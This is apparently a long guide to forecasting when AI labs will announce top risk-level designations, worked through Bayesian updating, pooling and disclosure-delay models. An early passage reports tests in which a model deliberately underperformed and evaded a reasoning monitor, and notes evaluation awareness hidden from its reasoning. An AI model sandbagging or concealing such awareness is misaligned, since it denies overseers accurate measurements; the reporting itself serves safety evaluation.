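Refusals also lower scores, because models trained to decline dangerous requests decline test questions too. On a biology test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability, the score was 90%. For some tests of Critical capability, OpenAI avoids the problem by using a variant that almost never refuses.

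A model that recognises a test and does badly on purpose is harder to catch than one that openly refuses. OpenAI checked whether Astra could deliberately underperform by telling it to do so. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that underperformed in secret.

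Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they show what it can do, not what it tends to do. But in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes without showing it in its reasoning, and he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If he is right, published ratings will fall further behind what models can do, even at labs that publish every result promptly. In cybersecurity, users and outside researchers may notice that a model can carry out attacks it failed at in testing, but few people could safely make that kind of discovery in biology.

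### Reasons to wait and reasons to tell

A Critical rating burdens both the lab and its customers. Besides the requirement to halt development, OpenAI now runs extra monitoring on Astra whenever it uses tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* gives the company's estimate that its internal monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. A high rating also attracts attention from governments. The Decoder reported that the Trump administration was planning to review new models before release, and that Astra was expected to be the first.

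Labs also have reasons to disclose a crossing. Concealing one risks a lab's reputation, since employees know what the tests found and could reveal it. If an unrated model causes harm, earlier silence will look much worse than an unnecessary warning. OpenAI was under scrutiny over Hugging Face in August, so silence about a still more capable model would have been especially risky. A Critical rating also has some commercial value, because it is evidence to customers and investors that the model is powerful.

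A lab may also want its rivals to disclose. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI has called for rules that would make AI companies publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. A lab can argue for such a rule more easily after publishing its own figures.

In Astra's case, the reasons to disclose outweighed the reasons not to, and OpenAI disclosed nearly four weeks before the release. I would not infer much from this about other labs, or about OpenAI in a quieter month.

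### What the law requires

Three sets of rules limit how long a lab can delay disclosure, and all of them apply most strongly when a model is released. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they deploy each new frontier model, a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including unreleased ones, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but these summaries are confidential.

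New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one occurred. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to affect the July forecast.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most capable models before they put it on the European market, with a short extension in some cases. They report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. In their frameworks, they must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. Those estimates would be useful to forecasters, but signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where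 these help to assess or reduce the risks.

None of these rules forces a lab to announce publicly that an unreleased model has reached its top risk level. They make it difficult to release such a model without disclosing the assessment, so a forecaster should pay close attention to release dates. Before a release, the lab can largely choose when to make an announcement.

### The two-step model

A forecaster can include the disclosure gap by splitting the question in two:

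chance of designation by the deadline = chance of a crossing at least d months before the deadline × q

Here d is the delay between a crossing and its announcement, and q is the chance that the lab announces a crossing at all, given that the crossing happened early enough.

In the running case, the trend gave a 56% chance of a crossing by 31 December, assuming a threshold one doubling away on average and a doubling time of 4.7 months. If the published rating lags the crossing by one month, the crossing has to happen by the end of November, 4.7 months after the forecast date. That is one doubling, the mean of the forecaster's range, so the chance falls to 50%. The table shows the effect of longer delays and more distant thresholds, with q at 1.

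| Assumed mean distance to the threshold | No delay | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 56% | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| 2 doublings | 30% | 25% | 21% | 17% |
| 3 doublings | 12% | 9% | 7% | 5% |

Each month of delay lowers the forecast in the top row by about six points, which is less than the effect of moving the threshold by one doubling. Nobody knows the delay in advance, but the average delay is enough to make the forecast. If delays of zero, one, two and three months are equally likely, the forecast is 47%, the same as with a fixed delay of a month and a half.

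Delays matter more to a forecaster who accepts OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 was below Critical and so rules out a crossing before 10 July. A one-month delay then lowers the forecast for December from 41% to 33%. It lowers the forecast for 31 August from 11% to 4%, because the delay takes up more than half the available time.

OpenAI's 25-day delay with Astra is the best available guide to d at the Critical level, and it gives 51%. But the 25 days start from the company's first public doubt. Any time between the crossing and that doubt would make the delay longer, so a month is closer to a minimum than to a typical value.

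Estimating q is harder, because outsiders never learn of a crossing that a lab keeps to itself. A forecaster might put q at 90% for OpenAI in cybersecurity, because the company sells its models and has to publish ratings for those it releases. That would lower the 50% to 45%. A lower figure makes sense for self-improvement, since a lab can benefit from a model it never sells.

### A designation without a crossing

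The two-step model leaves out the cases in which a lab announces a level that its model has not reached. Labs do this knowingly when they make a precautionary designation, so the full calculation needs another term:

chance of designation = (c × q) + ((1 − c) × f)

Here c is the chance of a crossing early enough, and f is the chance that the lab designates a model without one. With c at 50%, q at 90% and f at 10%, the total is 45% plus 5%, or 50%, so the chance of a false alarm exactly offsets the chance of silence. With f at 30%, the forecast is 60%, higher than the 50% from the trend alone.

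The GPT-6 Astra card reports that OpenAI treated the model as High in biology as a precaution. Astra passed the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for High. It passed one of these, on laboratory knowledge, only when refusals counted as correct answers, and OpenAI thought that two of the three might be saturated. On the fourth test, about fixing errors in published laboratory procedures, Astra scored 45% against a threshold of 54%, even after the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI noted that studies of people working in laboratories might eventually change its conclusion.

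OpenAI has never lowered a precautionary rating, and in November it found that its newer models met the High level in biology. This doesn't prove that the earlier ratings were correct, since a lab's models can reach a level months after the lab first applies the safeguards for it.

For Critical, f is probably much smaller than for High, since OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High straight away but kept testing Astra before making the designation. A question that counts "cannot rule out" as a designation would have a higher f and a shorter delay, which both raise the forecast. If the question requires OpenAI to state that a model meets Critical, f is close to zero, and the forecast should be lower than the trend estimate.

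## How can the three kinds of evidence be turned into one probability?

On 10 July 2026, the forecaster in the running case had three pieces of evidence. OpenAI's record of past moves gave a 26% chance of a Critical designation in cybersecurity by the end of the year. The GPT-5.6 card, published the day before, placed the company's best rated models near but below the threshold. AISI had found that the newest public models were ahead of the trend in cyberattack tasks.

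Such evidence can be combined by averaging several probabilities, or by starting from one probability and updating it with each further piece of evidence. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) describes both approaches for a decision maker who has consulted several experts. The decision maker can take a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, or treat their opinions as data and combine them with a prior using Bayes' rule.

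Averaging suits several complete answers to the same question, such as forecasts from five colleagues who have all looked at the same case, while updating suits separate observations that each bear on the question without answering it. With the July evidence, averaging gives 39% and updating gives 68%.

### Averaging several answers

The simplest average is the linear opinion pool. For forecasts p₁ to pₙ, and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, it is

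pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

If three colleagues put the probability of a designation at 20%, 30% and 55%, their pooled forecast with equal weights is 35%. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies the pooling methods that statisticians had proposed by then. It focuses mainly on how a group forms a common belief and how someone should use the opinions of several experts. In both cases, the opinions being combined are complete answers.

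A forecaster who knows how large each forecast's past errors were can do better than weighting the forecasts equally. Bates and Granger (1969) used past errors to weight two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, and found that the combination could have a lower average squared error than either set alone. If two unbiased forecasts have independent errors, and their average squared errors are v₁ and v₂, the best weight for the first is v₂ / (v₁ + v₂). If v₁ is 4 and v₂ is 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the combination has an average squared error of 0.8. This is lower than the better forecast's 1 because the errors of the two forecasts partly cancel.

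Nobody can calculate such weights for risk levels, because that would take a long series of past forecasts from each kind of evidence, and by July 2026 OpenAI had moved up only twice under its current framework. Doing without them may lose little accuracy. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a literature review, concludes that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) discusses the usual explanation, which is that forecasters have to estimate the best weights from limited data, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the weighting improves it. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default, and a forecaster who departs from them needs a reason specific to the case.

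Another way to average is the geometric mean of odds. The forecaster converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean of odds gives more influence to forecasts near 0 or 1 than the ordinary average does. Suppose one colleague says 20% and another says 1%. The ordinary average is 10.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 4.8%. If the second colleague's figure drops to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only to 10.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.6%. The larger drop is better if the second colleague has good evidence for the lower figure, but worse if the colleague is careless with small numbers.

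The geometric mean of odds also fits well with Bayes' rule, because the order of pooling and updating makes no difference. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 10% and 50%, and then see new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. They get 57% whether they pool first or update first. With the ordinary average, pooling first gives 63% and updating first gives 55%.

Geometric pooling has its own flaw when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 50% chance of a designation by the end of the year, but one puts 40% on the third quarter and 10% on the fourth, and the other reverses those figures. Geometric pooling across the three outcomes (third quarter, fourth quarter, neither) gives a 44% chance of a designation, while the ordinary average gives 50%.

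People who study forecasting still disagree about which method of combining probabilities should be the default. In 2014, the statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues compared methods on answers from about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the ordinary average or the median. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues for the ordinary average. In one of its examples, a person who knows nothing about a subject hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, with no idea which to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. But if exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability is the average, 5.5%.

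That argument applies to the trend calculation, which gave 50%, 25% or 9% after a one-month delay, depending on whether the Critical threshold was on average one, two or three doublings away. Because these figures rest on competing assumptions, a forecaster who finds the three equally plausible should take their ordinary average, 28%, and one who thinks the shortest distance is more likely should give the 50% more weight.

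### Updating on separate evidence

The forecaster needs a starting probability, which is then updated with the odds form of Bayes' rule once for each piece of evidence. The record is a natural source for the starting probability because the forecaster can calculate it without knowing anything about the latest models. The forecaster then uses the card and the cyber results to adjust for how the present case differs from a typical period in the record.

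For the card, the forecaster estimates how often the latest card would place the best model just below the threshold, both in periods that end in a Critical designation within six months and in periods that end without one. Estimates of 60% and 30% give a ratio of 2. The record already includes OpenAI having designated nothing Critical, so the ratio concerns only how near the models were to the threshold. If the models had been unable to find even the vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits that OpenAI reported, the rating would still have been "does not reach Critical", but the ratio would have been well below 1.

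For the cyber results, suppose that measurements this far above trend would appear in 45% of periods that end in a designation and 15% of the others, for a ratio of 3. A forecaster can check this ratio by working out how much ordinary results would have lowered the forecast. On the same estimates, results in line with the trend would appear in 55% of the first group and 85% of the second, a ratio of 0.65, which would have lowered a 26% forecast to 19%. A forecaster who would not have lowered the forecast after ordinary results should not raise it after good ones, and should choose a ratio closer to 1.

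The stronger safeguards on GPT-5.6 had a ratio of about 1, since OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each successive launch since February.

The ratios of 2 and 3 are assumptions, because no one has a set of past cases from which to measure them. Ratios of 1.5 and 2 would be equally defensible.

Updating and averaging are also more closely related than their formulas suggest. Bordley (1982) developed a general Bayesian approach to combining forecasts and showed that it leads to Bates and Granger's results in some special cases and to a geometric average in others. So Bayes' rule can produce an average if the forecasts are related in the right way. Averaging goes wrong when they are not, as in the July case.

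### The July forecast worked through

The record's 26% is odds of 0.35. Each row of the table applies the ratios for the evidence it uses.

| Evidence used | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record alone | 0.35 | 0.35 | 26% |
| Record and card | 0.35 × 2 | 0.70 | 41% |
| Record and cyber results | 0.35 × 3 | 1.05 | 51% |
| Record, card and cyber results | 0.35 × 2 × 3 | 2.11 | 68% |

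Averaging the forecasts in the first three rows is an easy mistake. The ordinary average of 26%, 41% and 51% is 39%, as is the geometric mean of odds. This is lower than the 41% forecast from the record and the cyber results alone, even though the card should raise it.

The average is too low because the 41% and the 51% both start from the record, so the three figures include the record three times but the card and the cyber results only once each. Averaging therefore gives the record its full weight and the other two a third of theirs. With a geometric mean, the odds rise by a factor of 1.8, the cube root of 2 × 3, when the evidence justifies a factor of 6.

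An average of this kind can never be higher than its highest member. If three independent pieces of evidence each had a likelihood ratio of 2, each alone would give 41%, and so would their average, but updating on all three would give 74%. Averaging also mishandles irrelevant evidence. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 should change nothing, but it gives 26% alone, and including that figure lowers the average for the three kinds of evidence from 39% to 36%.

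Some forecasters correct for under-reaction by "extremizing", which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. This usually pushes a forecast away from 50%, which would be a mistake here. A power of 2.5 turns 39% into 25%, which is below the record even though the evidence favours a designation. The forecast has to be pushed away from the record instead. The geometric mean multiplied the record's odds by 1.8. Cubing that factor, because there are three figures, gives about 6 and restores the forecast of 68%.

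But 68% is probably too high, because it treats the card and the cyber results as independent when both partly reflect the same improvement in the same generation of models. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, a 1981 paper by the statistician Robert Winkler, found the combined forecast quite sensitive to such dependence. The trend calculation also gives a lower figure: 50%, after a one-month delay, if the forecaster took the card as a sign that the threshold was about one doubling away. Moving from the record's 26% to 50% multiplies the odds by 2.8, less than half the factor of 6 that gives 68%. The trend calculation relies on its own guesses, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but a forecaster who reached 68% in July and then got 50% by a different method should have rechecked the ratios. A forecast between 50% and 68% was defensible on the day.

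### After 10 July

Updating makes it easy to revise the forecast when news arrives, because the forecaster can start from the last figure. Time passing without an announcement also changes the forecast. By 7 August, four more weeks had passed with no move in any category, and the window had shrunk to 4.8 months. The probability based on past crossings fell from 26% to 21%, and with the same two ratios the forecast fell from 68% to 62%.

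That day, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. If a lab would make such a statement in 50% of periods that end in a designation and 5% of periods that do not, a ratio of 10, the forecast rises from 62% to 94%. A more cautious colleague who had ignored the card and the cyber results, and was still at the record's 21%, would go to 73%. The gap between them shrinks from 41 points to 21 because strong evidence makes earlier choices matter less, though the cautious forecaster's remaining 27% doubt is high after such a statement.

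The designation on 1 September doesn't show that 68% was the right forecast in July, or that 39% was wrong. Events with a 39% chance happen often, and on this question alone an unfounded forecast of 99% would have scored better than either. The 68% forecast gave a yes 1.7 times the probability that the 39% forecast did, so somebody who had no preference between the two methods beforehand should now put about 64% on updating, the method that produced the 68%. If designations happened in 68% of such cases, it would take about 18 questions, on average, for the outcomes to favour the higher forecast by 20 to 1.

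Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who chooses likelihood ratios for July after learning what happened in September can easily justify generous ones. The July evidence was about GPT-5.6 and other public models, while the designation went to a model on which no outside group had published results, so a forecaster could have been right about the date with only a vague idea of why.

### How the deadline changes the weights

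The three kinds of evidence deserve different weights for a deadline next month than for one in two years. Research on averaging forecasts gives little guidance on how to change the weights. In a later paper, Granger listed how to combine forecasts more than one period ahead as an unsolved question in the field. For risk levels, though, the trend calculation can show which inputs matter for a given deadline.

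The table gives the chance that a model will have crossed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity by each deadline. The deadlines are counted from 10 July 2026, and the chances don't include any delay for the announcement. In the second and third columns, the doubling time is 4.7 months and the average distance to the threshold varies. In the last two, the average distance is two doublings and the doubling time varies.

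| Deadline | Threshold 1 doubling away | Threshold 3 doublings away | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2026 | 34% | 4% | 17% | 12% |
| 31 December 2026 | 56% | 12% | 47% | 20% |
| 10 July 2027 | 85% | 38% | 91% | 37% |
| 10 July 2028 | Over 99% | 92% | Over 99% | 75% |

For the August deadline, the distance to the threshold makes a difference of 30 points and the doubling time only 5. Very little progress can happen in seven weeks at any plausible speed, so the forecast depends almost entirely on how capable the models already are, and the lab's latest rating is the best evidence of that. For a deadline one year away, the doubling time makes a difference of 54 points, more than the distance does. For one two years away, the doubling time makes a difference of 25 points and the distance 8.

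For a forecast a few weeks ahead, then, the current rating should get the most weight. Labs usually announce a new level with a new model, and OpenAI's flagship releases of 9 July and 3 September were eight weeks apart. The record alone gives a 9% chance of a Critical designation by 31 August. The card's ratio of 2 shouldn't be reused here, because it was estimated for a deadline almost six months away. A lab that has just published a rating is unlikely to replace it within seven weeks, even if its models are close to the next level. With a ratio of one half, the forecast is 5%. The trend calculation gave 4% for the same date, allowing for a one-month delay and assuming OpenAI was right about GPT-5.6. The designation came one day after that deadline, so even a sensible low forecast came close to looking wrong.

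A rating also outweighs the other evidence when it suggests the lab may reach a higher level. On 7 August, the words "cannot rule out" were public, so a doubling time would have added almost nothing to a forecast for September.

For forecasts a year or two ahead, the trend should have the most weight, if there is a good one. By then a lab will have replaced the models that its current card describes, perhaps several times. The record's assumption of a constant rate also causes larger errors over longer periods. For July 2028 the record gives 66%, while the trend gives at least 75% under every set of assumptions in the table.

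The trend's advantage depends on its speed staying within the range the forecaster allows for, and even the people who measure the trend can be surprised. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. Two did, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had better data on cyber trends than any outside forecaster, so its wrong prediction is a reason to use a wide range of doubling times, including fast ones, and to allow for a sudden jump when a lab is about to release a new flagship model.

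The record matters most when the other evidence is weak. This can happen when nobody measures the capability well, when the lab's wording doesn't make clear how far the model is from the threshold, or when the lab publishes little. A forecaster may then have no good reason to move far from the starting point, and a likelihood ratio of 1.2 describes the evidence better than a ratio of 3.

### Critical in biology by the end of 2027

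For example, a forecaster asking on 4 December 2026 whether OpenAI would designate a model Critical in biology by 31 December 2027 had to look almost 13 months ahead. A capability trend would be the most important evidence over that period, but biology has no trend worth extending, so the only reasonable forecast is a wide range.

The record gives 25% on biology's own wait for Critical, which is the better comparison, and 47% on all the waits for Critical.

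The GPT-6.2 card of 17 November contains evidence in both directions. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was beginning to prepare for crossing the Critical threshold. If OpenAI would write this in 80% of cases where a Critical designation follows by the end of 2027, and in 40% of cases where none does, because careful labs prepare early, the likelihood ratio is 2. But GPT-6.2 Astra was barely ahead of GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the Critical level. Such a result might appear in 40% of cases with a designation and 60% of cases without one, a ratio of two thirds. This second ratio shouldn't be lower, because outside evaluators disagreed about the model and it may have held back in the tests.

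| Start from the record | Flat scores only (ratio 2/3) | Both (ratio 4/3) | Preparation only (ratio 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18% | 31% | 40% |
| 47% | 37% | 54% | 64% |

With both pieces of evidence, the forecast is between 31% and 54%. The earlier allowance for a new framework, a 30% chance of a rewrite that halves the probability, lowers the range to between 26% and 46%.

Other evidence from the autumn barely changes these figures. On 30 October, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use, and rated it High in biology. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions, so comparing the two helps show how much ability refusals were hiding. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-6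 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and answered 63.3% correctly. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly, or 85.0% when refusals count as correct. The two models' shared ability probably lies between 78.3% and 85.0%, close to the 80% that OpenAI takes as a sign of High. Refusals had therefore hidden a good deal of ability, but the result gives no sign that the model is close to Critical. A test for High cannot show much about Critical in any case, so the ratio is close to 1.

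The release makes it somewhat easier for OpenAI to declare a crossing in biology. The company can now sell a biology model to a short list of vetted customers, as it does with GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical, so a Critical rating in biology would not have to keep a model off the market altogether. thezvi adds that he would worry more about a possible misjudgement in biology if OpenAI's models were not already at Critical in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity rating may also reduce the pressure on OpenAI to be early with a biology rating, because the company already applies its strongest safeguards to these models.

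Later in November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its models can design new protein shapes, and the sequences to build them, through reasoning and ordinary code, without using specialised biology models. In laboratory tests with a company called Onava, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to their targets in all five cases, though specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. An internal research model matched or beat specialised models on many design tasks. The result is impressive, but none of the tests concerned threats, and a lab with improving models would probably publish something like it whether or not a Critical designation was coming. Even a generous likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise a 31% forecast only to 35%.

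Another person's forecast is best averaged with the forecaster's own, because it is a complete answer to a similar question. *AI and Biological Risk*, an online article written after the release of GPT-5, predicts that AI will be able to support human experts in developing novel biological weapons by late 2026, and novices by early 2028. The first prediction resembles one of OpenAI's two routes to Critical, although "support" is weaker than OpenAI's word, "enable". A forecaster who accepted the late-2026 date might put the chance of a Critical designation by the end of 2027 at 80%, allowing for delay and for OpenAI reading its threshold strictly.

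The article also expected AI to be able to help novices acquire and deploy biological weapons by late 2025. The randomised trial with models from mid-2025 found no benefit to novices on its main measure. This is some reason to think the article's dates are too early, though the trial was small and tested only laboratory work. A weight of one tenth seems enough for the article.

Averaging is also the way to combine the two starting points, since they rest on rival views about which past waits resemble this one. With two thirds of the weight on biology's own wait and one third on all the waits for Critical, the 26% and 46% combine to 33%. Giving the article a tenth of the weight raises this to 38%. A forecaster who has to give one number could reasonably choose anything from 30% to 40%. The range from 26% to 46% better reflects the evidence, but even that range depends on two assumed ratios.

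If the question counts a precautionary designation, the upper half of the range is more plausible than the lower half.

The forecast is also likely to change. If OpenAI wrote in its next card that it could not rule out Critical in biology, a likelihood ratio of 10 would immediately raise the forecast from 33% to 83%. If nothing happened, the estimates would fall. On 31 August 2027, with four months left and no move in biology or self-improvement since December 2026, the estimate would be 7% based on biology's own wait and 13% based on all the waits for Critical.

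## When is the same evidence counted twice?

The 68% forecast for July relies on the assumption that the GPT-5.6 card and AISI's cyber results are independent given the outcome, meaning that if we knew the outcome, knowing one would not help us predict the other. If both partly reflect the same fact, multiplying their likelihood ratios counts that fact twice. This usually makes a forecast too confident, but one version of the error makes the probability too low. The error is easy to make without noticing because labs, outside evaluators and forecasters share much of their data.

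### One index under several names

Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a pupil's ability from whichever questions the pupil answered. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method can score a model on any subset of the benchmarks. A lab can therefore add its own tests and produce its own version. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic copied Epoch's code. Most of the roughly 300 models in Anthropic's version come from Epoch's public dataset, but most of the benchmarks are internal.

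Anthropic has included this version, the AECI, in its system cards since Claude Mythos Preview. The company fits a line through the scores of its best models over time and checks whether newer models score above the line. The line up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic also calculates the ratio of the recent slope to the earlier one, which bears directly on its threshold for AI research.

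The ratio alone does not determine the rating, because the speedup has to come from AI. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also argued that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. Still, a forecaster who extends the AECI trend and then updates on Anthropic's rating counts much of the same evidence twice.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) compares two readings of Mythos Preview. Outside estimates put the model on trend on Epoch's index, while on Anthropic's version it looked like about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A commenter objected that both readings used the data points Anthropic had published. Averaging them would look like a compromise between two sources, when the choice was between two ways of analysing one dataset.

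Converting the index into other units makes the overlap harder to see. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (forecastingaifutures) converted the jump in Mythos Preview's index score into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which gives 87 hours when starting from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (abstatisticalconsulting) made a similar conversion using scores read off Anthropic's plot. The 87 hours are calculated from the index, although they look like a METR measurement. METR's tasks were too short to measure a time horizon that long. A forecaster who has already used the AECI jump should therefore not update again on the 87 hours.

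By November 2026, there were three estimates of how much faster Anthropic was improving. thezvi gives them as at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 card, about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model, and 1.9 in METR's report. They differ largely because newer internal models were added to one series, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence for a doubling. A forecaster who started at 30% and gave each figure a likelihood ratio of 2 would reach 77%. The latest figure replaces the others, so the forecaster should apply the ratio only once, which gives 46%.

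METR's agreement with Anthropic may also count the same evidence twice. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had given METR its scores for unreleased models and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that he is also the company's responsible scaling officer. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. If that report announces a crossing, the 1.9 figure will be part of the reason for the announcement, so it won't be separate confirmation.

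OpenAI also has its own version of the index. thezvi discusses it right after the tests behind GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating in self-improvement, and notes that it has too few data points to show whether the model is on trend or above it. Astra's card also includes outside cyber evaluations by AISI and Irregular, so a forecaster could find the same AISI result in AISI's own report, the card and a news story. Some of the benchmarks OpenAI used to assess Astra were public, so outsiders could also follow them.

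Overlap is harder to see when two groups run different tests. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024 and called this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. The two series follow many of the same models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses both among its four measures, and says that Epoch would like to add benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. If labs concentrated training on those two fields, both series would speed up even if other abilities did not, so their agreement is good evidence about programming but much weaker evidence about biology.

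Forecasts can also reuse another source's data. Naam observes that well-known charts predicting an imminent takeoff in AI capabilities often rely on the same idea and data as METR's chart. Someone who updates on METR's trend and then on several of these forecasts may be counting METR's tasks many times.

### Cards for related models

OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna in a card for a limited preview of GPT-5.6, then repeated the wording in its card of 9 July. If the forecaster in the running case had given each card a ratio of 2, the July forecast would have risen from 68% to 81% on almost no new information. Counting the three models separately would be worse, since OpenAI assessed them together.

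Anthropic sometimes states the overlap explicitly. It wrote in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model "does not advance our capability frontier". Its rating for Opus 5 relies on comparisons with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview but scored lower, about one point above the old trend line, so it could not change the slope of Anthropic's best scores.

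A card for a smaller model is some evidence about the next flagship if nobody has seen a recent flagship card. Once a flagship card is out, the smaller model's card should have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for a higher designation, unless the two cards differ in some way, such as new wording about a threshold or a new group of tests for a higher level.

### Crowds that have read the card

A community forecast on a site such as Metaculus combines the judgements of people who have probably read the latest card, seen the trend charts and thought about past designations, so updating the forecast on the card counts the card twice.

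Suppose a crowd forecast stands at 35% the day before a card comes out and at 45% a week later. A forecaster who thinks the card deserves a likelihood ratio of 2 should apply it to the earlier 35%, which gives 52%, or accept the crowd's reading and stay at 45%. Applying it to the later 45% would give 62% and count the card twice, because the crowd's odds have already risen by a factor of 1.5.

The size of the correction depends on how quickly the crowd's members respond to new evidence. On 10 July the GPT-5.6 card was one day old, and a crowd forecast from that morning would have reflected few people's reactions to it. If a question has only a handful of forecasters, or many who never return to update, the crowd forecast can stay out of date for weeks. The forecaster should check the history of the crowd's forecast before deciding how far it already reflects the card.

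### Discounting the record for secrecy

The disclosure gap belongs in a forecast that starts from the chance of a crossing, such as the July trend calculation. Allowing for a one-month delay and a 90% chance of an announcement lowered that forecast from 56% to 45%.

The record of past crossings uses announcement dates, so delays and unannounced crossings have already lowered its rate. Applying the same two discounts to its 26% would give 20%, which is too low. Likelihood ratios can include the same correction. The ratio of 3 for the cyber results comes from comparing periods that end in a designation with periods that do not, so it allows for a lab's reluctance to announce.

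Adjusting the record for disclosure makes sense only if disclosure has changed. If a lab announced 90% of its crossings during the period the record covers but will announce only 60% from now on, its rate of announced crossings falls by a third, and a 26% probability becomes about 18%.

The trend forecast can also lead to counting the GPT-5.6 card twice. That forecast used the card to estimate that Critical was about one doubling away, and gave 50% after allowing for a month's delay. A forecaster who then multiplied the odds by the card's ratio of 2 would reach 67%, but would be using the card a second time.

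### How much to correct

The correction for two overlapping pieces of evidence depends on ρ, their correlation given the outcome, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. The correlation has to be conditional on the outcome because any two useful indicators of a designation will tend to rise together before one, and that alone is no reason to discount them.

Suppose each piece of evidence is a noisy score. It averages +m in cases that end in a designation and −m in the others, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with variance v. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a score x is then

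L = 2mx / v

Now take two equally informative scores, x₁ and x₂. Their average still centres on +m or −m, but averaging cancels some of the noise. With independent scores the variance falls to v / 2, and with correlated scores it falls only to v(1 + ρ) / 2. Putting the average and its variance into the formula gives

combined L = (L₁ + L₂) / (1 + ρ)

The forecaster adds the two logarithms, as in Bayes' rule for independent evidence, and divides the sum by 1 + ρ. In the July case, the logarithms of 2 and 3 add up to 1.79. With a correlation of 0.5, dividing by 1.5 gives 1.19, so the two pieces of evidence together multiply the odds by 3.3 instead of 6.

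| Correlation | Combined likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 49% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 46% |

The last row is a limiting case that could not occur exactly, because two perfectly correlated scores of equal strength would have the same ratio, not ratios of 2 and 3.

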